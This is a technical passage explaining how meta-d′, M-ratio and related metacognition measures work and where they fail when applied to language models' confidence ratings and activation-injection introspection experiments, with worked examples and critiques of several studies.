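To find what an ideal observer would do, put the zero of the evidence scale at the midpoint between the two curves. Control evidence then has a mean of −d′/2 and injection evidence a mean of d′/2. The observer says yes above c, and says it with high confidence above a second, higher criterion, $c_{\text{yes}}$. A hit is an injection trial with evidence above c, and a high-confidence hit is one with evidence above $c_{\text{yes}}$. Dividing one share by the other gives the rate of high confidence among hits:

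$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{hit}) = \frac{1 - \Phi(c_{\text{yes}} - d'/2)}{1 - \Phi(c - d'/2)}$$

Here Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The control curve gives the same rate for false alarms:

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{false alarm}) = \frac{1 - \Phi(c_{\text{yes}} + d'/2)}{1 - \Phi(c + d'/2)}$$

The "no" answers work the same way below c, with their own criterion, $c_{\text{no}}$.

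With d′ = 1.5, c = 0 and high confidence beyond 0.75 on either side, the ideal observer gives high confidence to 0.500/0.773, or 65%, of its right answers and 0.067/0.227, or 29%, of its wrong ones. Model F's rates of 70% for right answers and 54% for wrong ones are much closer together, so its confidence is a weaker indicator of whether it is right.

### Fitting meta-d′

Model F might also use a looser standard for high confidence than the observer in the example. The fit allows for this by adjusting the confidence criteria along with meta-d′. For each candidate value of meta-d′, one can place the criteria so that an ideal observer matches the model's 70% on right answers, then compare the rates on wrong answers:

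| Candidate meta-d′ | Distance of confidence criteria from zero | High confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.39 | 70% |

Model F's rate was 54%, so its meta-d′ is about 0.75.

An exact match is possible here because there are only two confidence levels and the counts are symmetrical. With more levels, software looks for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, maximise the log-likelihood

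$$\log L = \sum_{s,r,y} n_{s,r,y} \,\log P(y \mid s, r)$$

where $n_{s,r,y}$ is the number of trials of type $s$ with answer $r$ and rating $y$. A scale with four ratings gives 16 counts, and the fit has seven free values: three confidence criteria on each side, and meta-d′. The probabilities take the trial type and the answer as given, so the fit uses the ratings and not how often the model was right.

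The fit also needs a position for the threshold between yes and no. Maniscalco and Lau set it by holding the relative criterion, c/d′, at its observed value. In their example, d′ is 3 and c is 1, so the threshold lies below the upper curve's mean of 1.5. With a meta-d′ of 1 and c still at 1, the threshold would lie above that curve's new mean of 0.5. Keeping c/d′ at one third puts the threshold at 0.33, in the same position relative to the two curves.

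They also fit the "yes" and "no" ratings with separate criteria, because a model may need more evidence for a confident yes than for a confident no. Pooling the answers would lower the model's score because of this difference. For example, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 and confidence criteria at −1 and 1 gives high confidence to 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. If the criteria move to −1.5 and 0.76, meta-d′ is still 2 and the rate for wrong answers stays at 14%, but the rate for right answers falls to 54%.

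Maniscalco's page *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* has Matlab and Python code for the fit.

### M-ratio and the difference score

M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. It is 0.75/1.5, or 0.5, for Model F and 1 for an ideal observer. The alternative measure subtracts d′ from meta-d′, which gives −0.75 for Model F and 0 for an ideal observer.

The two measures can disagree about which model is better. If Model G has a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 2.25, its difference is also −0.75, but its M-ratio is 0.75. Its meta-d′ is three times Model F's, so its ratings are much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the better measure for deciding which of a model's reports to believe, while M-ratio shows how well the model uses the evidence it has.

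Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the rating. This interpretation is useful, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. In Maniscalco and Lau's simulation of 10 million trials with a d′ of 2, adding noise to the evidence behind the ratings lowered meta-d′ to 1.07. The noise had the same standard deviation as the evidence itself. But Fleming and Lau note that confidence criteria that shift from trial to trial also lower M-ratio, and the fit can't distinguish these shifts from added noise.

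### Meta-d′ on injection trials

The injection question suits this method because it has two possible answers and the experimenter knows which is right. The experimenter only has to ask the model for a confidence rating after each yes or no.

A high M-ratio would still not show that a model detects injections as such. If the injected vector pushes the model towards "yes", it raises d′, and if confidence depends on the same evidence, it raises meta-d′ by the same amount, so the M-ratio stays at 1. The controls for this push are therefore as necessary here as they were for d′.

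An injection may also lower the model's confidence in both "yes" and "no" answers, as it may have done with Ferrara's Qwen model. Maniscalco and Lau's response-specific meta-d′, which fits the ratings for each answer separately, would then be positive for "no" and negative for "yes". A single meta-d′ could average the two into a value that looks normal.

Meta-d′ cannot be computed from injection trials alone or control trials alone, because it measures the distance between two distributions and each kind of trial supplies only one. An experimenter who wants to hold the intervention constant has to use the Type 2 AUROC instead.

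### When the numbers can't support an M-ratio

The M-ratio is meaningless for the Qwen model, which always answered "no". The log-linear correction gives a d′ of about 0.007, which comes entirely from the slightly different numbers of intervention and control trials. A meta-d′ of 0.5 would then produce an M-ratio of about 70. The relative criterion would be about 350, so the fit would have to put the threshold more than 170 standard deviations from the midpoint.

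A model that uses both answers but barely detects the injections has a milder version of the same problem. With 54 hits and 46 false alarms in 100 trials of each kind, d′ is 0.20, with a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.55. Even if meta-d′ were known to be exactly 0.2, the M-ratio could be any value above 0.36 or below −1.3. Taking the logarithm of the ratio compresses extreme positive values but is undefined for negative ones. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which means more than about 69% accuracy for an unbiased observer.

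Very good performance is also a problem, because the fit requires wrong answers. Many models never claim an injection on control trials, so they have no false alarms to compare with their hits on confidence. Model A had two false alarms. Researchers often add a small constant to every cell of the table to avoid zeros, but this can change the result. If a model gives four false alarms, all with low confidence, adding half a trial to each cell raises the share of false alarms with high confidence from 0% to 10%.

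Even with a moderate number of errors, the M-ratio estimate is imprecise. If Model F had completed only 100 trials of each kind, it would have made about 45 errors, and the 95% interval for its 54% would run from 39% to 69%. If we treat the other rates as exact, its M-ratio could then be from about 0.05 to 0.9. With the full 2,000 trials, the range is still about 0.37 to 0.64.

Meta-d′ is also hard to estimate well when ratings hardly vary. In Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point scale when judging whether someone had deleted "the" from a sentence. Two points are enough for a fit, but they give only one pair of Type 2 rates per answer, which is too few to check the signal detection model's assumptions. If every rating is the same, the ratings provide no information about meta-d′.

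Rahnev's exclusion rules are a reasonable first check. He excluded people who were right on fewer than 60% or more than 95% of trials, and people who gave the same answer or the same rating on more than 85%. A language model that detected 20% of injections and raised no false alarms would fail the same-answer rule, because with equal numbers of injection and control trials it would answer no 90% of the time.

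Unequal variance is harder to notice because the fit still returns plausible numbers. Take the earlier example in which injection evidence has a mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, with a threshold of 1. Suppose that an observer bases its confidence on exactly the evidence behind its answer, and is highly confident if that evidence is more than 1 from the threshold. Fitting the equal-variance model to each answer separately gives:

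| | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 1.33 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| "No" answers | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The wider injection curve alone makes the observer seem to have very good insight into its "yes" answers and poor insight into its "no" answers. Mixing strong and weak injections would widen the curve in this way. Maniscalco and Lau show that the opposite mistake is also possible, because an unequal-variance model fits the ratings well when an observer has equal variances but worse insight into one kind of answer.

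For this reason Maniscalco recommends assuming equal variance unless the experimenter can estimate the slope from an ROC curve that doesn't use the confidence ratings. In experiments with people, researchers usually build such a curve by varying the payoffs or the share of signal trials. With a language model, they could build it from P(yes), which is available before the model gives any rating.

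The method also needs a two-choice decision. Naming one of 50 concepts and answering an open factual question don't meet this requirement. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that M-ratio is close to 1 by construction for open factual questions.

### Hierarchical estimation

Researchers typically fit each person's data separately, then average the M-ratios or compare groups with a t-test. This gives a person with three errors as much weight as one with a hundred. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) instead fits everyone's data in a single Bayesian model.

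The model treats the logarithm of each person's M-ratio as a draw from a group distribution, whose mean and spread it also estimates. On the log scale, ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. When a person makes few errors, their ratio is uncertain, so the estimate moves towards the group mean, while the estimate for a person with plenty of data stays close to the value their own ratings imply. The model also handles empty cells without added constants. Fleming chose a prior wide enough to cover 167 ratios from earlier experiments, and reports that in simulations the method did better than fitting each person separately when data were scarce.

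In a language model study, the experimenter has to decide what to treat as a subject. Twenty runs of the same model with the same prompt are repeated samples from one subject, and treating them as 20 subjects would make the result look more general than it is. Concepts or prompt wordings are better candidates, because the spread between them is evidence about whether the result would hold for new ones. With only three or four models in a study, the data provide very little information about a distribution of models, and the group estimate will depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

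### M-ratios above 1

An ideal observer's metacognitive efficiency can't exceed 1, but people's sometimes does. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* calls this superefficiency and notes that it is not well understood. One explanation is that the confidence rating uses information that the decision didn't. Fleming lists hunches and further processing of the stimulus as possible sources. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that decisions and confidence may rely on partly parallel streams.

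A language model can gain information between its answer and its confidence rating, because it processes more tokens in between, and if the injected vector is still active, those tokens carry more evidence. An M-ratio of 1.3 could then mean that the model detected the injection more clearly after it had answered. The experimenter could test this by removing the vector before the confidence question.

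Rahnev warns that M-ratio can exceed 1 for reasons unrelated to extra information. Combining several difficulty levels in one fit inflates the ratio, so an experimenter who injects at four strengths should fit each strength separately. He also warns that a ratio below 1 need not mean the observer lost signal between the decision and the rating.

### Information measures and noise models

Dayan proposed a measure in 2023 that needs neither bell curves nor a two-choice decision. Cacioli, who applies it to language models, describes meta-I as the mutual information between confidence and whether the answer is right. Dayan also defined several normalised versions, and Cacioli uses the one that divides meta-I by the entropy of accuracy, the total uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

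$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

This measure is 0 if confidence carries no information about accuracy, and 1 if accuracy can be predicted perfectly from confidence. It works when the answers are concept names as well as when they are yes or no. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) demonstrates measures of this family on a face-matching task with people.

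Model F's ratings carry 0.014 bits of information about accuracy, out of 0.77 bits of uncertainty, for a normalised score of 0.018. The ideal observer with the same d′ and a 65% and 29% pattern scores 0.083. If its d′ rose to 3 and its confidence criteria stayed the same, it would score 0.25. The measure therefore has no fixed value for ideal use of the evidence, and a low score may only mean that the task is hard. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often the model is right, but the score still depends on d′, which is the problem that led to meta-d′.

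Small samples inflate mutual information, as they did with concept names. With 200 trials and two confidence levels, ratings unrelated to accuracy would give about 0.004 bits on average, over a quarter of Model F's score. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the ratings 2,000 times and subtracting the average result.

Noise models instead rely on more assumptions. In Shekhar and Rahnev's model, the decision follows ordinary signal detection theory, but the confidence criteria vary randomly from trial to trial. The score is the amount of this variation, called meta-noise, so lower is better. In CASANDRE, from Boundy-Singer and colleagues, observers are unsure how noisy their own evidence is, and the score is the size of that uncertainty, called meta-uncertainty.

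These models describe how errors enter confidence ratings, so an experimenter can check whether the ratings fit that description. An experimenter can also use them to estimate a single score across several difficulty levels, which would suit an experiment with several injection strengths. However, neither model's score can go below zero, so neither can represent a language model whose rating draws on more information than its answer. The assumption that either kind of noise describes a language model needs to be tested.

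### How the measures compare on human data

In a *Nature Communications* paper, Rahnev tests 17 measures on real confidence ratings. Five are meta-d′, the Type 2 AUROC, two correlations and the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Ten more are the ratio of each of these to the value that signal detection theory predicts, and the difference from that value. The last two are meta-noise and meta-uncertainty. The data come from six experiments in which between 10 and 484 people made two-choice judgments about what they saw.

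Rahnev tested whether the measures respond to worse confidence ratings by altering a small share of trials, lowering confidence by one point if the answer was right and raising it by one if the answer was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 at 6%. He then assessed each measure's precision by comparing its drop with how much it varied between batches of unaltered trials. Meta-uncertainty was the least precise, at a little over half the average precision of the others.

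The larger differences were in what else moved the scores. The table gives Cohen's d, the change in standard deviations, for some of the measures. A good measure would be near zero in both columns:

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| Type 2 AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 |
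| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | +0.06 | +0.27 |

Meta-d′ depends on task difficulty as strongly as the Type 2 AUROC does. This is expected of a measure of sensitivity rather than efficiency, but it means that meta-d′ alone can't show that one model monitors itself better than another. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes most of the dependence. Subtracting d′ overcorrects, so a model would tend to look worse on an easier task. Difficulty has only a small effect on meta-uncertainty, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because noise in a measure also shrinks its Cohen's d.

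Rahnev found no clear effect of response bias on any measure, but he tested only ten people, using a two-point confidence scale, and treats the finding as preliminary. Of his results, this one matters most for injection experiments, where many models have a much stronger bias against answering yes than people do in a typical perception task.

The number of trials made a large difference:

| Trials | Average correlation between halves of the data, all measures | Agreement of M-ratio between days |
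|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The increase from 0.42 to 0.86 is surprising, because the standard formula for doubling the length of a test predicts about 0.60. Guggenmos found a correlation of only about 0.7 for M-ratio with 400 to 600 trials, which Rahnev attributes to datasets that mix conditions. The poor agreement between days partly reflects changes in the people. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change between days, so repeating the experiment with a reworded prompt would be a closer equivalent to retesting people on another day.

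Rahnev concludes that M-ratio is still a good default, but advises confirming results with meta-noise or meta-uncertainty if task difficulty or overall confidence could explain them. He recommends at least 100 trials per person, or 400 for studies of individual differences. Those numbers suit experiments that average over many people. Measuring one language model's M-ratio takes thousands of trials, with enough wrong answers of both kinds, as Model F's wide interval at 200 trials shows.

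## What metacognitive measures show about language models

Only a few researchers have fitted meta-d′ to language models, mostly using questions about the outside world, such as whether a sentence is positive or the answer to a trivia question. The results show how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of access to internal states, because a model may be able to estimate its chance of being right from the question alone.

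### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend meta-d′ for AI systems wherever the task allows it. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers:

- Task A: Is this sentence or fragment positive or negative?
- Task B: Did this sentence come from speech or writing?
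- Task C: Has someone deleted a "the" from this sentence?

Each sentence went into a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in response to a single prompt. Each estimate for task A uses 20,000 trials because the models made few errors on that task. Estimates for the other tasks use 10,000 trials each.

| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
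|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| A | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| B | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| B | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| C | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| C | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| C | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

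All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changes between tasks, but its AUROC falls from 0.87 on task A to 0.73 on task B. Someone who saw only the AUROCs would conclude that GPT-5 monitors itself much worse when it judges speech and writing. Its lower d′ on task B explains part of the drop. Coarser ratings probably explain some of the rest, because the models used the full five-point scale only on task A.

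AUROC and M-ratio can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on task A has a higher AUROC than Mistral on task B (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 versus 0.77).

Mistral's result on task C shows why a paper should report both AUROC and M-ratio. Its AUROC of 0.55 is barely above chance, but its M-ratio of 0.69 looks respectable. An unbiased model would get about the same AUROC and meta-d′ if it gave the higher of two ratings to 89% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The AUROC shows how little those ratings help someone decide which answers to trust. The M-ratio relies on the signal detection model to estimate how much of the evidence the ratings reflect.

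Some features of the design could have raised or lowered the M-ratios. The sentences in each task vary in difficulty, which tends to inflate the ratio, as Rahnev warned. On task A, where people had labelled the sentences, wrong labels would tend to lower it. With a d′ of 3.24, an unbiased model is wrong on only about 5% of trials, so a 1% labelling error rate would account for about a fifth of the apparent errors, and many of these would be high-confidence answers. The comparison between models is also uneven, because GPT-5 used its default medium reasoning effort and DeepSeek ran with reasoning turned off.

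### Adjusting answers to a stated risk

In separate experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, or didn't mention risk. They asked for no confidence ratings and looked mainly at how the criterion c moved. A lower c means that a model needs more evidence for the first answer, and a higher c means that it needs more for the second. The results for task A were:

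| | c, first answer risky | c, no stated risk | c, second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

GPT-5 moved away from the risky answer in every task. The other two models usually did too, but by less, and each had one case with no significant change.

A model could shift c without taking its uncertainty into account, by switching some answers at random to avoid the risky word. But its d′ would then fall, because it would also switch answers for which it had strong evidence. If GPT-5 started with a d′ of 3.24 and a c of 0.25, it would have to switch at random about 35% of the answers that used the risky word to reach a c of −0.63, and its d′ would drop to about 1.9. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ on this task, so GPT-5 must have switched mainly the answers for which its evidence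 was weak. This argument doesn't apply to task C, where GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between the prompt without a stated risk and the one that made the first answer risky.

This ability is useful, but a model could have it without monitoring its own answers, by applying a different threshold to the evidence behind the answer. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models in either set of experiments have genuine self-monitoring.

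Risk prompts could still help with injection experiments. If a model never reports an injection on control trials, a prompt that describes missing one as a serious error might lower the model's threshold enough to produce the false alarms needed to calculate d′.

### How one result changed over three versions

Cacioli studied confidence in open-ended answers in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, and the main result changed each time he revised the paper. He tested four open-weight models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. Each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in each answer instead of asking the models to rate it.

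Version 1 ranked the models by M-ratio, although trivia questions don't offer a choice between two answers. The fit treated right answers as signal trials, wrong answers as noise trials and confidence as the rating. d′ and meta-d′ therefore came from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio had to be close to 1. The remaining variation comes from unequal spread in the evidence. These M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slopes of the models' ROC curves in z-coordinates.

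Version 2 replaced the M-ratio with normalised information, the share of the uncertainty about accuracy that confidence removes. This reversed the comparison between models. Mistral, the least accurate, now had the most informative confidence (0.328), and Gemma-2, the most accurate, had the least informative (0.143).

Version 3 corrected the answer key. The original scorer accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or was at least 85% similar to one, so it could reject a full sentence containing the right name. Human checks showed that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

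| Version | Measure | Scorer | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M-ratio | Original | Opposite direction to version 2 |
| 2 | Normalised information | Original | −1.00 on both question sets |
| 3 | Normalised information | Corrected | −0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.00 on Natural Questions |

A scorer that rejects correct answers because they are long can create an apparent link between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers with high confidence and 50 long answers with low confidence, and is right on 30 of each. Its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the scorer rejects half of the correct long answers, the AUROC rises to 0.65. Something like this may have happened to Mistral. In the four subject areas that both versions report, the correction lowered Mistral's information score by 0.12 to 0.14, while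 no other model's score moved by more than 0.024.

The perfect inverse ordering was not strong evidence, because it came from only four models. With four models, the probability of a perfect rank correlation by chance, positive or negative, is one in 12, and the probability of one with a magnitude of at least 0.80 is one in three. The large number of trials makes each model's score more precise but doesn't add any models. The matching result on Natural Questions in version 2 used the same four models and the same scorer, so it was not an independent replication.

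Several findings survived the correction, some with changes:

- The most informative model's score was still about twice the least informative one's, and Gemma-2 was last on both question sets.
- Confidence was least informative about science and technology for all four models. Version 2 had reported geography as Gemma-2's weakest area.
- Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy but changed the information score by at most 0.027 for three of the models. Llama-3-Base's score changed by 0.103.
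- The ROC slopes still differed between models, from 0.78 to 1.18.

The slopes need some caution because their values depend on the estimation method. Cacioli's earlier paper found slopes below 1 in every condition for the three models whose data this study reuses.

One result became stronger in version 3. If a model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, its accuracy rises, and the size of the rise now follows the information scores in perfect order:

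| | All questions | Most confident half | Gain | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 points | 55% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 points | 59% |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 points | 47% |

This agreement is limited evidence, because the gain and the information score both measure how well the same confidence values sort the same marked answers. An accurate model also has less room to improve. When the scores are adjusted for this, in the last column, Llama-3-Instruct ranks ahead of Llama-3-Base.

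The corrected scorer still marks some correct answers as wrong. When people checked another 630 answers from seven models without knowing which model had written each one, 18.4% of the answers the scorer had rejected were correct. This error rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4, so another correction could change the order again.

### How the rating scale changes the score

Cacioli avoided stated confidence percentages because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured this tendency in six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

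When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and answered 85% of those questions correctly.

Models still favored multiples of five on unusual scales, though less strongly. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but the models chose one of them at least 58% of the time. Up to 21.2% of a model's ratings on that scale were clearly outside the allowed range. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 60 for no confidence to 100 for certainty, the models' ratings stayed close to 100 instead of spreading out. A model that treats "60" as fairly sure, regardless of the instructions, will look overconfident on such a scale.

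This is good evidence that the number a model states reflects its habits in choosing numbers as well as its confidence. The second main claim, that a scale from 0 to 20 improves metacognitive efficiency, has weaker support. M-ratio was higher on the shorter scale for all seven models in that comparison, by 0.03 to 0.08. But *Beyond 0–100* calculates both d′ and meta-d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off. Cacioli abandoned M-ratio because of this same problem.

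The published numbers point the same way. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio recovers the d′ behind it:

| 0–100 scale | Accuracy | meta-d′ | M-ratio | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1.84 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 1.51 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1.42 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 76% | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 72% | 1.52 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
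| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 1.22 | 0.62 | 1.97 |

The implied d′ is almost the same for every model, although accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. In an unbiased two-choice task, those accuracies would correspond to d′ values from about 0.9 to 1.8. The M-ratio column is therefore roughly the meta-d′ column divided by two, and doesn't correct for how good each model is at the questions. On the 0–20 scale, Llama-4-Scout's meta-d′ rose by 2% but its M-ratio rose by 9%, so its implied d′ must have fallen by about 7%. Dai and Wang report that accuracy stayed the same, so a real Type 1 d′ shouldn't have fallen because of the new rating scale.

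The poor results for short scales may come partly from the cut-off for high confidence rather than from the models. Dai and Wang count confidence as high if it is above 90% or 95% of the scale, so only the top number qualifies on scales of 0–5 and 0–10.

The size of the calibration gain also depends on how answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, moving to the 0–20 scale lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Computing Type 2 AUROC for each scale would test more simply whether the shorter scale helps, because it needs neither a cut-off nor a Type 1 d′.

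Liu and colleagues describe another ratio, from the DMC framework. Like M-ratio, it divides one sensitivity by an estimate of the model's sensitivity on the task. For any such ratio, readers should check that the denominator comes from the model's answers, not its confidence.

### Judging the question instead of oneself

Even a correctly calculated score may not measure self-inspection. A model can often identify a hard question from its text, because it asks about an obscure person or requires many steps. If the model assigns low confidence to such questions and high confidence to easy ones, its confidence will predict its accuracy.

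Model D in the calibration example had an AUROC of 0.74. Suppose it gave its 95% ratings to easy questions and its 75% ratings to hard ones, judging difficulty only by the wording. Its overall AUROC would still be 0.74, but its AUROC within each group would be 0.5. Anyone who could judge the questions equally well could have given the same ratings without seeing Model D's answers.

M-ratio doesn't solve this problem. Take a model that is unbiased on a two-choice task, where half of the questions are easy and half are hard. It gives high confidence to every easy question and low confidence to every hard one, so its ratings carry no information about which answers are wrong within either half. Fitting all the questions together gives:

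| d′ on easy questions | d′ on hard questions | Overall d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

In the first row, a model that judges only the questions scores almost like an ideal observer of its own evidence. GPT-5's M-ratios of 0.83 to 0.87 could arise in a similar way if the sentences vary enough in difficulty. On the sentiment task, it may be impossible even in principle to tell whether a model is judging the sentence or its own evidence. A sentence with mixed feelings gives weak evidence for either answer, and a model that detects the mixed feelings is detecting a property of the sentence rather than of itself.

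Difficulty also complicates comparisons between models. In version 2, Cacioli pointed out that an accurate model gets the obvious cases right, so its remaining errors are near misses that are hard to detect from its confidence. A more accurate model could then get a lower metacognitive score without being worse at monitoring itself. The pattern this argument explained had mostly disappeared in version 3, but the argument still applies to other studies.

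A question's difficulty depends on which model is answering. A question about an obscure footballer is easy for a model whose training data covered him and hard for one whose data didn't. A model that accurately predicts its own failures must therefore have some information about its own abilities, but that information could be general. The model may have learned from text that language models make mistakes in arithmetic, just as it may have learned that it is a transformer. It can apply such a fact to a new question without access to its current state.

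A few controls can narrow down the explanations:

- The experimenter can ask the same question many times at a temperature that produces both right and wrong answers, and compare confidence within each question. The difficulty of the question is then constant.
- They can show another model the same question and answer, and ask for the chance that the answer is right. If its ratings predict the first model's accuracy equally well, the first model's ratings give no evidence of special access.
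- They can ask each model to predict the accuracy of both. Self-knowledge should give each model an advantage in predicting itself, beyond any difference in how good the two are at making predictions.

Different answers to the same question differ in content, so the first control doesn't rule out that a model lowers its confidence because the name it has just written looks wrong. The second control covers this, provided that the other model knows about as much as the first. Kim and Kang found that models barely distinguished supplied correct answers from plausible wrong ones. This may not show that producing an answer gives a model extra information, because plausible wrong answers are probably harder to spot than the wrong answers a model produces itself.

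Token probabilities avoid the difficulty objection in one respect, because they come directly from the process that produced the answer, but they aren't self-reports. Cacioli describes them as a measure of fluency. He defines monitoring as how well an internal signal separates right from wrong answers, without requiring a separate system to inspect the signal. By that definition, his scores measure monitoring.

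Unlike a trivia test, an injection experiment can use the same prompt in every trial, so that the wording gives no clue about whether the model will be right. Any relationship between the model's confidence and its accuracy must then come from the altered activations or from text the model wrote after the alteration. If the model gives its confidence rating before writing anything about the concept, the relationship would come mainly from the activations. The factual control questions are still necessary because the injection could lower confidence in every answer.

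## Unscorable answers, sampling error and null results

Experimenters can't score every answer a model gives to an injection question, and the answers they do score are only a sample. Either problem can create an apparent effect or hide a real one, so both need checking before anyone trusts a null result, such as the one Ferrara published in August 2026.

### A null result from eight models

Ferrara took questions from 12 standard benchmarks and ran each one with and without altering the model's activations. After each run, he asked the model whether its computation had changed. He made more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models from seven families, and concluded that none of the models could distinguish intervention trials from control trials to any useful degree.

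The pooled AUROC of 0.5007 comes from only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The other sets of trials were much smaller:

| Set of trials | Models | Complete pairs | d′ | 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several intervention strengths | 2 | 11,216 | 0.0039 | 0.0017 to 0.0062 |
| Several layers and kinds of component | 3 | 1,113 | 0.022 | 0.000 to 0.046 |
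| All eight models, one layer | 8 | 508 | 0.0000 | −0.041 to 0.043 |

A pair is complete if both answers are readable. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference score, so an AUROC of 0.5007 means the two yes rates differed by 0.14 percentage points. Over 11,216 pairs, that is about 16 extra yes answers on intervention trials.

Some smaller groups of trials gave larger d′ values, but these are very weak evidence of detection. Gemma-2-9B's d′ of 0.531 over 88 pairs is exactly what the 1/(2N) rule gives if two answers differ between the conditions. The largest value for any kind of component, 0.232 over 192 pairs, is what the rule gives if one answer differs. The AUROCs for these groups were 0.511 and 0.503.

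### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero. In the two-model set, the interval for d′ excludes zero, so a paper could claim detection on that basis alone. In smaller studies, researchers risk the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant difference as proof of no effect.

*Introspection or entropy* describes a test in which 14 open models had to say whether they detected a thought about a named concept, such as oceans. The injected vector was either for that concept or for a very different one. No model leaned significantly further towards "YES" when the vector matched the named concept. The post presents this as evidence that the answers aren't specific to the concept. That conclusion may well be right, but supporting it requires an upper limit on how large the difference could be.

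An equivalence test provides that limit. The experimenter chooses a margin δ and runs two one-sided tests, one against an AUROC of 0.5 + δ or higher and one against 0.5 − δ or lower. If the data reject both, the effect lies within the margin. Ferrara instead reports the smallest margin that the data support, which for an estimate above chance is

$$\delta = (\text{AUROC} - 0.5) + z_{1-\alpha} \times \text{SE}$$

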